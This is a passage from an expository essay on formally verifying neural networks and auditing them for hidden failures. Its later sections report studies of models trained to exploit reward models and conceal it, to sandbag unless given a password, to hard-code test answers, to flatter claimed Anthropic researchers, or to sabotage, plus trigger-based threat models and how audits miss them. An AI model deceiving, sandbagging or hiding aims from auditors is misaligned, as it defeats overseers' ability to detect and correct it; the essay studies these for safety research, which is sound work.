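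Growth rates matter more as lists get longer. The team trained another 604 networks on variants of the task, some with lists of 20 numbers. Brute force on those lists would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3. The cubic proof took under two minutes and certified 88.4 percent accuracy on average.

### Measuring understanding

To compare how much understanding each proof uses, the team defined a measure called unexplained dimensionality. It is the number of free parameters that would still have to be filled in by observation to describe the network's behaviour, if everything the proof assumes about the network's structure were true. Brute force assumes nothing about the structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ lists, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only five tables, such as one showing how much attention each number receives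 when another number comes last. The tables have 12,800 entries in all, or roughly 2¹⁴.

The team found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call this correlation "suggestive" and give no coefficient for it. It follows partly from the definition. Unexplained dimensions are the quantities a proof must check one by one, so a proof with more of them will usually take longer, regardless of how understanding relates to proof length. The order can also reverse among the shortest proofs, where simplifying the attention scores halves the unexplained dimensions but slightly increases the number of operations.

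A second comparison tests whether a more accurate interpretation gives a better bound for proofs of the same length. Several proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern in which the score depends only on the size of the number attended to. In the average network, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next one, but the ratio varies. Networks with a higher ratio fit the interpretation better and tend to get better bounds. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio accounts for 41 percent of the variation in the bounds. On the longer lists and larger vocabulary, the figure ranged from 22 to 42 percent. The effect is also small, with the bound improving by less than three percentage points for a network one standard deviation above average on this ratio.

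Across all the strategies together, however, proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds. Gross and colleagues recognise this as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group reverses when the groups are pooled. Their reasonable explanation is that understanding lets a proof compress the network, and more compression loses more information unless it is perfect. So more understanding gives better proofs only among proofs of about the same length.

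### Worst values for the unexplained parts

Researchers often test an interpretation by ablation, which means replacing the parts of a network that the interpretation ignores with zeros or averages and checking whether the network still works. Deleting the position scores was one such test. It suggests that position is unimportant but does not prove it, because the scores might matter on some input that nobody tried.

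The proofs instead use pessimal ablation, which sets each unexplained part of the network to the value that would do the most damage. If the network's answer is still right, it is right regardless of what those parts do.

The two near-tie lists show how assuming the worst about the direct path limits a proof. The copying path gives the number it copies about 22 points more than a typical alternative. With one 40 and three 38s, the 40 wins by about 13 points, but with one 40 and three 39s, it wins by only about 1.5. Entries in the direct path are typically about 2.5 in size, so the proof can still certify the first list but not the second, even though the network may well answer both correctly.

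A proof of this kind needs a specification (the output must be the largest number) and some account of how the network succeeds (it attends to the largest number and copies it). It does not need an account of how the network fails. The program finds the most harmful value of the direct path by taking the maximum of a table, and nobody has to work out why the path would take that value or whether any list combines all the worst values at once. So even if this view is right about understanding, it does not support the idea that a verifier must first know how failure happens.

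Knowing how the network works can still help us guess how it might fail. Once we know that it relies on a steep rise in attention, we can guess that near-ties are its weak point, much as the TimSort team could try to break the invariant once they had written it down.

### What a bound on accuracy leaves open

The cubic proof leaves about 787,000 lists uncertified. The networks actually get about 13,000 wrong on average, and a bound on accuracy alone would not show whether those errors are scattered or share a cause. Suppose someone tampered with a network to make it answer wrongly whenever the list begins 17, 5, 60. This affects 64 lists out of 16.8 million, so the network could still be more than 99.999 percent accurate. A lower bound on average accuracy would have to exceed about 99.9996 percent to rule out this trigger, but the true accuracy of these networks averages only 99.92 percent.

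The calculation contains more information than the average. The program proves that the network is right on particular groups of lists, then adds up their sizes. For a list inside a certified group, the guarantee is as strong as any from Reluplex. Gross and colleagues note that they can therefore bound performance under any distribution of lists, including one that an adversary chooses. But someone who cares about a particular kind of failure still has to identify which lists it concerns and check that the proof covers them, because the bound guarantees nothing about the uncertified 4.7 percent.

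### Errors that compound

With larger networks, the team worries most about what they call compounding structureless error. After an interpretation has described the main pattern in each part of a network, the remainder looks like noise. In practice these remainders are small and mostly cancel, but a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up.

The Max-of-4 network computes attention scores by multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). Each step up in a number's value raises its unscaled score by about 7. In the network the team studied most closely, the remainder shifts the gap between two numbers' scores by at most 1.85, which is harmless. But finding this out requires multiplying the remainders together in full, which is the work a shorter proof is supposed to avoid.

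Methods that need less computation give much looser bounds. Multiplying together the most that each of the four remainders can stretch a vector gave a bound of about 43, or six steps in value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is quicker to compute but gave 2,732. The whole range from 0 to 63 corresponds to only about 440, so under that bound the noise could overwhelm the algorithm. A method that does some of the multiplication lowered the bound to 5.67, while a version that does none of it gave 97. Switching from the first version to the second lowered the certified accuracy from 64 to 29 percent for the same network and interpretation.

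This happened inside one attention head. In a deep network, each layer's output feeds the next, so an overestimate in the first layer becomes a wider range of inputs for the second. If each layer multiplied the error by only five, ten layers would multiply it by almost ten million.

More interpretability might not solve this problem. An interpretation can describe the structure in a network, but a proof must also show that the parts left unexplained don't combine to produce large errors. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short, human-readable reason why they don't. Their experiment was meant to show the value of understanding, and ARC, which funded it, accepted that shorter proofs explain more. But ARC concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable as a long-term goal, and it wants to replace worst-case bounds with best guesses.

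### Modular addition and group composition

The Max-of-4 network has no ReLU layer, but most of the weights in ordinary transformers are in layers of that general kind. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a ReLU layer in networks that add two numbers modulo 59, so that 50 + 20 gives 11.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the two inputs a and b on a circle, at angles ka and kb for a few frequencies k, and average the two points. The midpoint lies along the angle k(a + b)/2 or directly opposite. A layer of 512 ReLUs then doubles the angle to k(a + b), and the network favours the answer c whose own angle matches. How the ReLUs double an angle remained unexplained. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral:

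$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{k}{2}(a+b)+\phi\right)\right]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi \;=\; \tfrac{2}{3}\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The right-hand side is largest when c is the correct answer. Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under the curve on the left.

This gives a short proof. The relevant part of the curve never has a slope steeper than 2, so the error of each rectangle is at most twice the distance between the points it stands for and the point where the neuron measures the height. Adding up these bounds takes one pass over the neurons, and the total holds for every a, b and c. For the four frequencies in the main network, the proof gives upper bounds of 0.48 to 0.70 on the relative error, while the true error is 0.03 to 0.05. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of the integration. Neighbouring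 errors partly cancel, but the researchers don't know how to use this efficiently.

They trained 151 networks, and 100 fitted the pattern cleanly enough for the full analysis. Where the integral was a good approximation, the median bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for a crude bound that doesn't use the interpretation. These bounds apply to the output of one layer, not to the network's accuracy. Accuracy is easy to check here because there are only 3,481 pairs of inputs, and the trained networks get all of them right.

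The same work shows that an account of how a network succeeds can wrongly predict where it fails. If a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre and the signal almost disappears. Anyone who knew only the algorithm above would expect mistakes there. But the neurons also carry a weaker wave at twice the main frequency, which supports the correct answer in those cases. The researchers noticed it because a formula without the weak spot fitted the network's outputs better than one with it (R² of 0.98 against 0.86).

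Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, obtained bounds on the accuracy of networks that learn to compose rearrangements of five objects. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements, the network has to output the single rearrangement that results from doing one after the other. Two accounts of such networks already existed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had stated that all the networks they studied, on seven different groups, implement a single algorithm based on multiplying matrices that represent the rearrangements. Stander and colleagues later studied the same task and argued for a different algorithm, based on sorting the rearrangements into classes called cosets.

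Wu and colleagues proposed a third account that includes parts of both, and then turned the coset account and their own into proofs. In the proof from theirs, the program uses the interpretation to build an idealised copy of the network. Because of a symmetry, the copy has the same margin between right and wrong answers on every input, so the program only needs to run it once. The program then bounds how far the real network departs from the copy. The real network must be right on any input where the margin is larger than the departure.

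On 100 networks, this took 0.75 seconds on average, against 2.20 for brute force. The average bound was 50.4 percent: about half the networks got a bound close to 100 percent and the rest got 0, although brute force showed an average accuracy of 100 percent. The researchers found that many of the networks with a bound of 0 did not follow the proposed algorithm, for example because some of its terms were missing. So networks with the same architecture, task and training had learned different solutions, and the interpretation of one didn't apply to another.

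The proof from the coset account gave a bound of 0 percent for every network. Wu and colleagues carefully avoid calling this a refutation. The coset account makes true observations about individual neurons, and another way of turning it into a proof might give a better bound. A useless bound is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation, even though a good bound is strong evidence for one.

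Theoretical work on these tasks has continued, with a different aim. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised networks built from square and cosine waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy on modular addition as the number of neurons goes to infinity. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses which representation of a group comes to dominate each neuron during training. Such results could suggest what to look for in a trained network. But to certify a particular set of weights, someone would still have to bound how far they are from the idealised weights, and errors are likely to compound at that step in larger networks.

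### Whether the understanding is necessary

In these experiments, researchers used what they knew about a network to write proofs far shorter than brute-force proofs. The results fall far short of showing that large networks can't be verified without such knowledge. Gross and colleagues say only that shorter proofs "seem to require" more understanding, and they leave open whether the method can scale. All the networks are tiny and all the tasks have exact mathematical definitions, so the researchers knew what a correct algorithm would have to compute before they looked for one, which nobody knows for a language model.

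Understanding the network also contributed less in this experiment than the table suggests. Most of the reduction in computation comes from the cubic proof, which works mainly because attention adds up contributions, as it does in every one-layer network of this design whatever its weights. Automatic verifiers similarly rely on a ReLU network being linear within each case. In an appendix, the team concede that until the proofs that simplify the attention scores, they "haven't really said much" about what the model is doing. Most of the insight up to that point is of the form "this quantity varies more in one direction than in another". The proofs that do rely on the learned algorithm reduce computation by a further factor of about 16 but give much weaker guarantees.

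People also devised all 102 strategies. If the short ones all use understanding, the researchers may simply have set out to use it. To show that understanding is necessary, somebody would have to prove that no short proof exists without it, or at least search hard for one and fail.

Automatic verifiers are the most obvious alternative to verifying a network by interpreting it. One of them, α,β-CROWN, finds useful structure without any interpretation, and it proves properties over regions with infinitely many points, where brute force is impossible. Wu and colleagues' claim that a verifier without an interpretation can't be expected to beat two trivial options, brute force and a bound of zero, is therefore too strong as a general claim about verification. So is the claim in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which uses compact proofs to grade explanations, that causal, mechanistic explanations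 are "generally required" for informative bounds.

Defenders of the view can fairly answer that those regions are usually small or have few dimensions, whereas the Max-of-4 proofs cover every possible input. But both papers compare their proofs with brute force, not with an automatic verifier, so they don't show how well a good verifier would do on the same networks.

Even where the proofs do use learned structure, a person may not have to find it. Singular value decomposition, a routine calculation that splits a table into patterns in order of strength, finds the dominant pattern in the attention scores. Gross and colleagues remark that they could describe this pattern in more detail but that the proof doesn't need it, so an automated search for compact proofs couldn't be expected to supply the description. If "understanding" means a description much shorter than the list of cases, such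 a search would have some, and the view comes close to being true by definition. If it means an explanation that a person can follow, the experiments show that having one can help, but not that it is necessary.

The copying step would be a good place to test this view. It has to carry 64 different numbers through a space of only 32 dimensions, and the team couldn't find a way to verify it with little computation. In the main text, they connect this difficulty with not understanding how the network does the copying. In an appendix, they suggest that the proof may need a better algorithm for checking convex hulls (the smallest convex regions that contain given sets of points). If a general-purpose algorithm of that kind shortened the proof without helping anyone understand the copying, that would count against the view.

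## The view that one must see how a failure would arise

The Max-of-4 proofs rest on an account of how a network gets the right answer. Some alignment researchers worry more about a network that passes every test for a bad reason. It might behave well only because of some condition that all the tests share, and behave badly once that condition changes. These researchers want to find the condition by looking inside the network, because they don't expect anyone to find it by trying inputs.

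### Conditions that tests never change

In 2018, Christiano imagined aliens who ran human evolution as a project to produce a mathematician. They take some humans away, train them on alien problems, and over a few generations weed out everyone who doesn't solve them faithfully. If the aliens only watch behaviour, they might conclude that the remaining humans will always do the work. If they could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans work only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a chance to escape. The aliens couldn't have seen this in their tests because none of the tests offered an escape.

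Once somebody has thought of a condition, a tester can often simulate it, but some conditions cannot be simulated. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two primes, published as a factoring challenge, and nobody is known to have factored it. A network that misbehaved only when its input contained the two factors could recognise them with a single multiplication, but no tester could write such an input. The failure could still occur in use, because somebody may well publish the factors after the network is deployed.

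A formal proof about every input would cover this one too, so the case for needing the failure mechanism is a practical one. Nobody can yet prove broad properties of large networks, and tests can't reach these inputs, so reading the mechanism may be the only way left to learn about them. (Whether anyone could write the specification without such knowledge is a further dispute.)

### Malign failures and reused computation

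Christiano separates benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and performs poorly. It may act erratically, or an attacker may exploit it. The network that labelled a sloth a race car failed benignly. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently but pursues a goal nobody intended. Christiano doubts that anyone can, or needs to, eliminate benign failures in the worst case. He is more hopeful about malign ones because of how networks are trained.

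A network gets all its intelligence from gradient descent, the standard training procedure, which can only improve computations that affect the network's results on training data. A part that never does anything during training therefore can't be intelligent. But a malign failure takes intelligence, since the system has to pursue the wrong goal competently. So the parts that would supply that intelligence must already be doing something on the training data.

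If this is right, researchers can run the network on data they already have and study the computations that occur, without searching every possible input. In the alien example, the humans are reasoning about how to stay alive during every lesson. Christiano goes further and suggests that a network that would fail malignantly under some condition must, in some sense, be testing for that condition throughout training.

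He called this discussion "extremely subtle" and warned that it is easy to go wrong without more precision. The discussion might go wrong in at least four places.

The argument applies to the intelligent machinery but not to the switch that redirects it. The same planner could pursue a good goal in training and a bad one later, and the only difference might be the result of one comparison, which is false on every training example. A comparison needs no intelligence, so the argument gives no reason to expect it to stand out in the training runs.

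It also assumes that the people looking have the data on which the network was really trained. If somebody planted a trigger, the triggered behaviour was exercised in training, but an auditor who has the weights and a cleaned-up data set will never see it run. (Formal results on planted triggers make this problem much sharper.)

The suggestion that the network must be testing for the condition looks weaker than the rest. People sometimes change their minds because of a fact or an argument they had never considered and so weren't checking for. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which develops Christiano's ideas, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger discusses a network that isn't deceptive now but would become so with more information or more time to think. Nothing in its training runs has to correspond to that later decision.

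Finally, a network may learn while it is in use. Hubinger considers a network that runs its own learning process and ends up following a policy that gradient descent never shaped directly. Training exercised the network's ability to learn, but not the particular plans and goals that this learning produces.

The distinction between benign and malign failures can also be unclear, as Christiano acknowledged. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, the search will tend to pick strategies that exploit the error, so a mistake that looked benign causes a competent search to work against the person's wishes.

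### Proofs as contests with an imagined adversary

Christiano also connected verification with the search for failures. An adversary looks for an input on which the network behaves badly, while verification tries to show that no such input exists. Optimisation theorists call such a pair of tasks the primal and the dual. One could verify the network by checking every input, but the list is exponentially long. On Christiano's picture, a proof system shortens the list by giving the adversary powers that a real one lacks. If this stronger adversary still can't produce a failure, a real one can't either, and the proof may be much shorter.

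In the worked example, the network's output is y = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). An honest adversary can choose only the inputs x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and the lowest output it can get is 0.

Interval arithmetic corresponds to an adversary that can also set h₁ and h₂ independently, each to any value in its range. The adversary gets −1 by choosing h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1. No input produces this pair of values, because h₂ is 1 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and then h₁ is also 1.

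Linear bound propagation allows fewer combinations of values that the real network can't produce. It requires h₁ = x₁ + x₂, but lets h₂ rise as far as the line (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2. The worst case has both inputs at 0 and h₂ at ½, although h₂ would be 0 there in the real network. This gives −½, the same bound as before.

Pessimal ablation in the Max-of-4 proofs gives an adversary the same kind of power over the unexplained parts of a network. Christiano lists more powerful versions. For example, when proofs are written in first-order logic, the adversary may choose any mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms and contains an attack.

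He hoped this might even allow a kind of verification without a written specification. One would take an outside process that recognises a catastrophe, extend it to judge the adversary's impossible situations as well, and then search for attacks. The result would no longer be an ordinary certificate, and he says only that it would have a subtle statistical interpretation.

Imagining an adversary supports this view less than one might expect. The adversary tries everything its powers allow, so nobody has to explain how the failure comes about. When it wins with a fake attack, people have to take away some of its powers, and for that they need a fact about what the network can't do, such as that h₁ and h₂ depend on the same inputs. That is knowledge of how the network works, though people can see from the fake attack where to look for it, much as the failed proof led the TimSort team to the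 stack.

### Describing an input without producing it

The usual way to address failures is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on inputs that an adversary has found to make it misbehave. This method cannot catch a failure triggered by the factors of RSA-2048, because the adversary would have to factor the number. Christiano therefore proposed a relaxed task, which Hubinger worked out in detail. The adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, for example "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048". They call this description a pseudo-input. An overseer then judges how the network would behave on inputs of that class.

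The aim is for the network always to behave acceptably, which is a weaker demand than performing well. An honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing useful. Write α for a description, and take all probabilities over the inputs the network will meet in use. Hubinger's decomposition is

$$P(\text{unacceptable}) \;\approx\; \max_{\alpha}\; P(\alpha)\cdot P(\text{unacceptable}\mid \alpha).$$

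P(α) is the probability that an input fits the description, and it is multiplied by the probability that the network misbehaves on such an input. If one input in a million will contain the factors, and the network would misbehave on nine-tenths of those, the product is 9 in 10 million. Calculating this doesn't require factoring anything, but it does require knowing what the network would do with the factors.

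The product is the probability that an input both fits α and leads to misbehaviour, so it cannot exceed the true probability of misbehaviour, and it equals that probability only if α covers every bad input. If a network had ten unrelated triggers, all equally likely to occur and to cause misbehaviour, a description of one would account for a tenth of the risk. The description "any input on which the network misbehaves" accounts for all of the risk, but the overseer learns nothing from it. Hubinger allows such descriptions and accepts that the overseer would then have to do all the work.

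To make these estimates, he says, the overseer needs transparency tools that supply at least some of the following:

- what the network knows about the world, including knowledge that doesn't show in its output
- which factors its decisions depend on most, so that if it behaves acceptably only under some condition, the overseer learns of the dependence
- what it would do in situations that nobody can construct, such as the RSA-2048 case
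- what it is searching for, if it runs a search at all.

No one has tools that do this for a large network, but Hubinger's proposal places the burden of proof sensibly. The overseer starts out uncertain and stays uncertain about any part of the network it can't follow. The adversary only has to describe a failure that the readable parts of an opaque network don't rule out, not demonstrate one. The difficulty is then finding a network that is competitive with ordinary ones and transparent enough for the overseer to become confident in it. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition, and he doesn't claim to know that such networks exist.

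One objection is that training against the overseer's judgement could teach the network only to look acceptable. Hubinger agrees that this is a main concern, but he answers that the judgement only has to work before the network becomes deceptive. Until then, the developers would face ordinary overfitting rather than a network that is trying to fool them. This would only help if they checked the network throughout training and caught the shift toward deception before it was complete.

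### Filan, Shah and the laptop

Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 for using this kind of understanding as a filter, without favouring any particular method for building a safe system. He wanted developers to be able to determine, before deploying a system, whether it could cause human extinction and whether it might try. They would have to do this without ever seeing it misbehave, since the first misbehaviour could be the catastrophe. He therefore wanted to define terms like "agent" and "preference" by a system's structure, because definitions based on performance apply only once the system is running. He also wanted a theory of which structures lead to bad behaviour, so that people examining a network would know what to look for.

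Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought the research useful but doubted this account of how it would prevent a catastrophe. He pointed out that despite years of training in computer science, he didn't understand at a mechanistic level how a laptop works. People design laptops to be intelligible and write textbooks about them, and trained networks have neither advantage.

Filan answered that laptops are transparent enough to the companies that make them. Shah said he would be shocked if anyone understood how a laptop loads a website, all the way down to the gates. Filan didn't think any single person had to. He thought it would be enough for people to understand each subsystem and how the subsystems combine, and to treat small errors in the gates as random. Shah then withdrew the example, saying he had only meant that such understanding is hard. He suggested that giving a laptop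 to nineteenth-century scientists would be a closer comparison, but added that even this overstated the difficulty.

They still disagreed about how the network would be made. If developers build and understand small modules one at a time, they can understand the whole network as laptop makers understand a laptop, but Shah expected such a network to perform too poorly compared with one trained all at once. If they train the whole network at once and study it afterwards, they are like people examining a laptop that fell from the sky. He mentioned a compromise, in which developers train a moderately capable network all at once, study its modules and reuse them in a more capable one.

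Shah also roughly estimated the cost, assuming that researchers had by then spent perhaps ten person-years on understanding one image classifier. At $250,000 a year, that is $2.5 million, or 50,000 times the roughly $50 it cost to train such a classifier. Filan expected later efforts to be cheaper because people would know what to look for. He also calculated from published scaling trends that training cost rises roughly as the 1.6th power of the number of parameters. The cost of understanding a network could therefore grow somewhat faster than the number of parameters without becoming a larger share of the total cost.

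Another of Shah's objections, which bears more directly on proof, is that programmers who use only their own code presumably understand it mechanistically, yet it often has bugs. Any summary of how a module works omits details, and the failure may lie in those details. TimSort's code, for example, broke its own invariant. Filan replied that one can retrain a module to fit the summary better, and hope that the remaining errors in different modules are unrelated and cause poor performance rather than catastrophe. That hope may be reasonable for benign failures, but relying on it means assuming that the malign failures he most wanted to detect won't occur.

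### Auditors searching for planted behaviour

Since 2025, researchers have tested whether people can find a failure that was deliberately planted in a model. In an auditing game that year, Anthropic gave four teams a language model that it had trained to exploit flaws in reward models (networks that score answers during training) and to conceal this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only query the model. The result suggests that greater access helps, but it doesn't show how much the weights and the data each contributed.

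A later copy of the model gives some support to Christiano's idea that the mechanism behind a failure is already visible during training. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an open model trained on documents about some fifty supposed quirks of reward models, such as rewarding film recommendations and needless decimal places. The model also learned to exploit quirks that were left out of its later training. After further training to conceal this, it almost never disclosed it, even to questioners who knew what it was hiding. Sampling tricks that exposed the original model in 1 to 11 percent of attempts failed on the copy.

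The team then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a network's internal activity into many features that people can sometimes label. One feature was active where the model added a film recommendation or a needless decimal, where it showed several of its other quirks, and on the documents that had taught it about them. One mechanism therefore seems to be behind many behaviours, but the team knew what they were looking for and ran the model on its own training prompts. The same feature responds to chemistry terms in the unmodified model, and the team say they don't know whether finding it would have helped an auditor.

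*AuditBench* replaced the human teams with an AI agent so that the game could be repeated. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests when discussing policy. The agent questions a model, with or without an extra tool, then makes ten guesses at its planted behaviour, and the run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone. The most effective tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts for the model being tested. One of these tools, which made the tested model continue raw text outside the chat format, raised the success rate to 58 percent.

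White-box tools helped less, and only on some models. They raised average success from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confession. They made the agent slightly worse on models with the stronger training against confession. No tool of either kind raised success by more than 2.1 percentage points on the hardest group.

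Two of the planted behaviours bear directly on whether one has to look inside a model. One set of models gave only positive feedback to people who said they were Anthropic researchers, and behaved normally with everyone else. Christiano worries about this kind of hidden condition. None of the white-box tools helped find it, but a black-box method did. The agent made a model write the user's side of the conversation, and the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs.

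Other models cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. A sparse autoencoder did show features about competitive programming, but the agent asked generic coding questions and missed the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues comment that checking a hypothesis is easy, but thinking of the right one among so many is hard. So an investigator may not be able to identify the failure even with a tool that shows part of the mechanism.

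A high score for a white-box tool can also mislead. *Pando* (2026) points out that the tool may only have prompted the auditor to ask better questions, whose answers would have been enough on their own. The benchmark therefore controls whether a model explains its decisions faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, prompting the model did at least as well as every white-box method. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found something similar in 163 models with planted biases about race, gender or age. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often black-box auditing recovered it, with a correlation of 0.79. Black-box auditing would presumably seldom recover the aims of a model that hid them competently.

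Most of these games are limited because the auditor knows there is something to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) mixed in innocent models. A red team prepared five language models. Two of them sandbagged, which means they did worse on some tests than they could, unless the prompt contained a password. The other three had harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

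The auditors had 160 person-hours and could read the models' activations but not train the models. They classified only one of the five correctly, flagging all three innocent models and missing a sandbagger. Linear probes (simple classifiers applied to the activations) correctly indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the oddities also triggered them in innocent models. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly.

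Yet training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbagging models, without anyone finding the password or understanding how the model checked for it. This counts against the view that one must see the mechanism, at least when the aim is to remove a failure rather than detect it. Taylor and colleagues caution that models that sandbag to pursue their own goals may be harder to fix than password-locked ones.

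Anthropic had more success with an easier test, in which some models were trained to sabotage the company but not to hide what they were doing. Anthropic had already built auditing agents that uncovered hidden goals in trials, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with such an agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two innocent models.

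It isn't clear how far these findings apply to failures that nobody planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results vary with how the behaviour was trained in. The narrow training used to plant a failure seems to change a small and fairly readable part of a network, so a failure that arose more diffusely could be harder to find. An audit that misses a planted failure is therefore more informative than one that finds it.

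### Finding a failure and excluding one

Someone who understands one failure mechanism can often prove that the failure exists by constructing an input that triggers it and running the network, as the TimSort team did with their array. If they can't construct the input, they can still estimate the failure's probability from Hubinger's formula. To prove that no failure exists, they would have to rule out every mechanism, including those nobody has thought of. Each description in the formula gives a lower bound on the probability of misbehaviour, but a safety claim needs an upper bound. Showing that every known mechanism is absent doesn't provide an upper bound unless someone also proves that the list of mechanisms is complete.

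Knowing how a network can fail is a very good way to refute a safety claim, and often a good way to discover what the claim should have covered. But the view is overstated, because this knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for proving a safety claim. The proofs about ACAS Xu ruled out every violation without describing how one would arise. An auditor who has described many ways a network could fail may still have missed others.

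In 2018, Christiano pointed out a further danger in acting on the mechanisms one finds. Suppose that of 100 candidate networks, 50 are sound, 45 have a failure that the available tools reveal and 5 have one that they don't. Discarding the 45 is a clear gain because it cuts the share of bad networks from 50 to about 9 percent, but the tools can't reveal any of the remaining failures. Training against the tools could be worse. If it fixed 30 of the 45 networks and merely hid the failure in the other 15, then 20 of the 100 would be bad and all 20 would pass inspection. Christiano concluded that developers who aren't highly confident in their methods should treat a malign failure found this way as a near miss and seriously rework the project, rather than train the failure away and carry on.

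Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deception in very capable systems. Current methods leave part of what a network computes unexplained, so a search that finds no deceptive mechanism is weak evidence that none exists. He doesn't expect black-box methods to be reliable either, and recommends using interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

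That position is modest and sensible, but layers of checks help less if they tend to miss the same systems. Two independent checks that each miss 20 percent of deceptive systems would together miss only 4 percent. The combined figure could be much closer to 20 percent if systems that conceal their aims in conversation are also harder to read internally. In *AuditBench*, models with stronger training against confession were harder for the agent to read in this way.

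Hubinger would answer Nanda's worry by changing the task. He has written that if somebody can hand you any model and ask whether it is deceptive, you have already lost. He would rather monitor training for a simpler property that a network must lose before it can become deceptive, such as myopia, which is roughly a lack of concern for anything beyond the immediate task. If a verifier could show that a network is still myopic, this would rule out every deceptive mechanism without anyone having to list them. However, the verifier would need an exact definition of myopia in terms of a network's internal structure, and Filan conceded that nobody had yet managed to define even more basic notions, such as "optimisation" and "belief", in that way.

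## The view that the understanding need not be human

ARC hopes to verify networks without first defining what a belief or a goal looks like in the weights. It agrees that people can't verify a large network without an explanation of how it works, but it doesn't think any person has to understand the explanation. ARC wants an algorithm to have a full understanding of the network, whereas most interpretability research aims to give people a partial one. ARC's *Competing with sampling* describes an explanation written in a formal language, perhaps as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. The algorithm would take this explanation as input and estimate some quantity, such as how often the network's output would be catastrophic.

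In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano applies this idea to a chess program. The explanation would let an algorithm estimate how often the program wins from a given position against a given opponent, with less computation than playing the games. The explanation would not teach anyone the rules of chess, and the algorithm would never output a statement that the program isn't trying to win. But if the program deliberately played badly in some positions, the estimate for those positions would fall, because whatever makes the program try to win is part of the reason it usually wins.

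People would still have to choose the quantity to estimate, and so decide what counts as failure. The explanation would describe how the network works, and the algorithm would use it to calculate how often the network fails, without anyone having to imagine the failure first.

### Why ARC gave up on proof

The Max-of-4 proofs needed worst-case assumptions about the unexplained parts of the network, which loosened their bounds. ARC connects this with the familiar difficulty in mathematics of proving that something has no structure.

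The digits of π are the standard example. Each digit from 0 to 9 makes up about a tenth of those computed so far. Mathematicians expect this to continue forever, but nobody has proved that it will, or even that 0 will keep appearing. A proof would have to rule out every pattern that might favour or suppress a digit, including patterns nobody has thought of. ARC's other examples include the behaviour of some cryptographic hash functions, which scramble data, and the spread of a gas across a room.

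The leftover terms in a network raise the same difficulty. Suppose an answer depends on 100 of them, each worth +1 or −1, and the network fails only if they add up to 60 or more. A proof that uses no facts about how the terms are related has to allow for a total of 100, so it can't rule out failure. If the terms are as unrelated as 100 coin tosses, the chance that the total reaches 60 is less than one in a billion. But even if they are unrelated, nobody may be able to prove it.

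### The presumption of independence

ARC therefore assumes that things are unrelated until somebody points out a relation between them, which it calls the presumption of independence. Under this presumption, the best guess is that one tenth of π's decimal digits are 0s.

A simple example shows how such a guess changes. A quarter of whole numbers are divisible by 4, and a sixth are divisible by 6. If the two properties were unrelated, 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24 of all numbers would be divisible by both. Then someone points out that both kinds of number must be even. Half of all numbers are even, and among those, half are divisible by 4 and a third by 6. The new estimate is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, which is correct.

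A heuristic explanation is an argument from some identified structure to a best guess, on the assumption that there is no more structure. ARC notes that interpretability researchers already reason this way. In one image classifier, they found a unit that responds to curves and feeds into a later curve detector, and they took this to explain the later unit. To prove it, they would have to show that no other unit cancels the signal on the way, but they assume there is none because nobody has found one.

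ARC compares the algorithm it wants, a heuristic estimator, with a proof verifier. A proof verifier takes a statement and a supposed proof, and accepts or rejects the proof. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a list of arguments, and return an estimate of the expression's value. Neither has to find the proof or arguments itself. If an argument proves that the value lies between two limits, the estimate must lie between them too.

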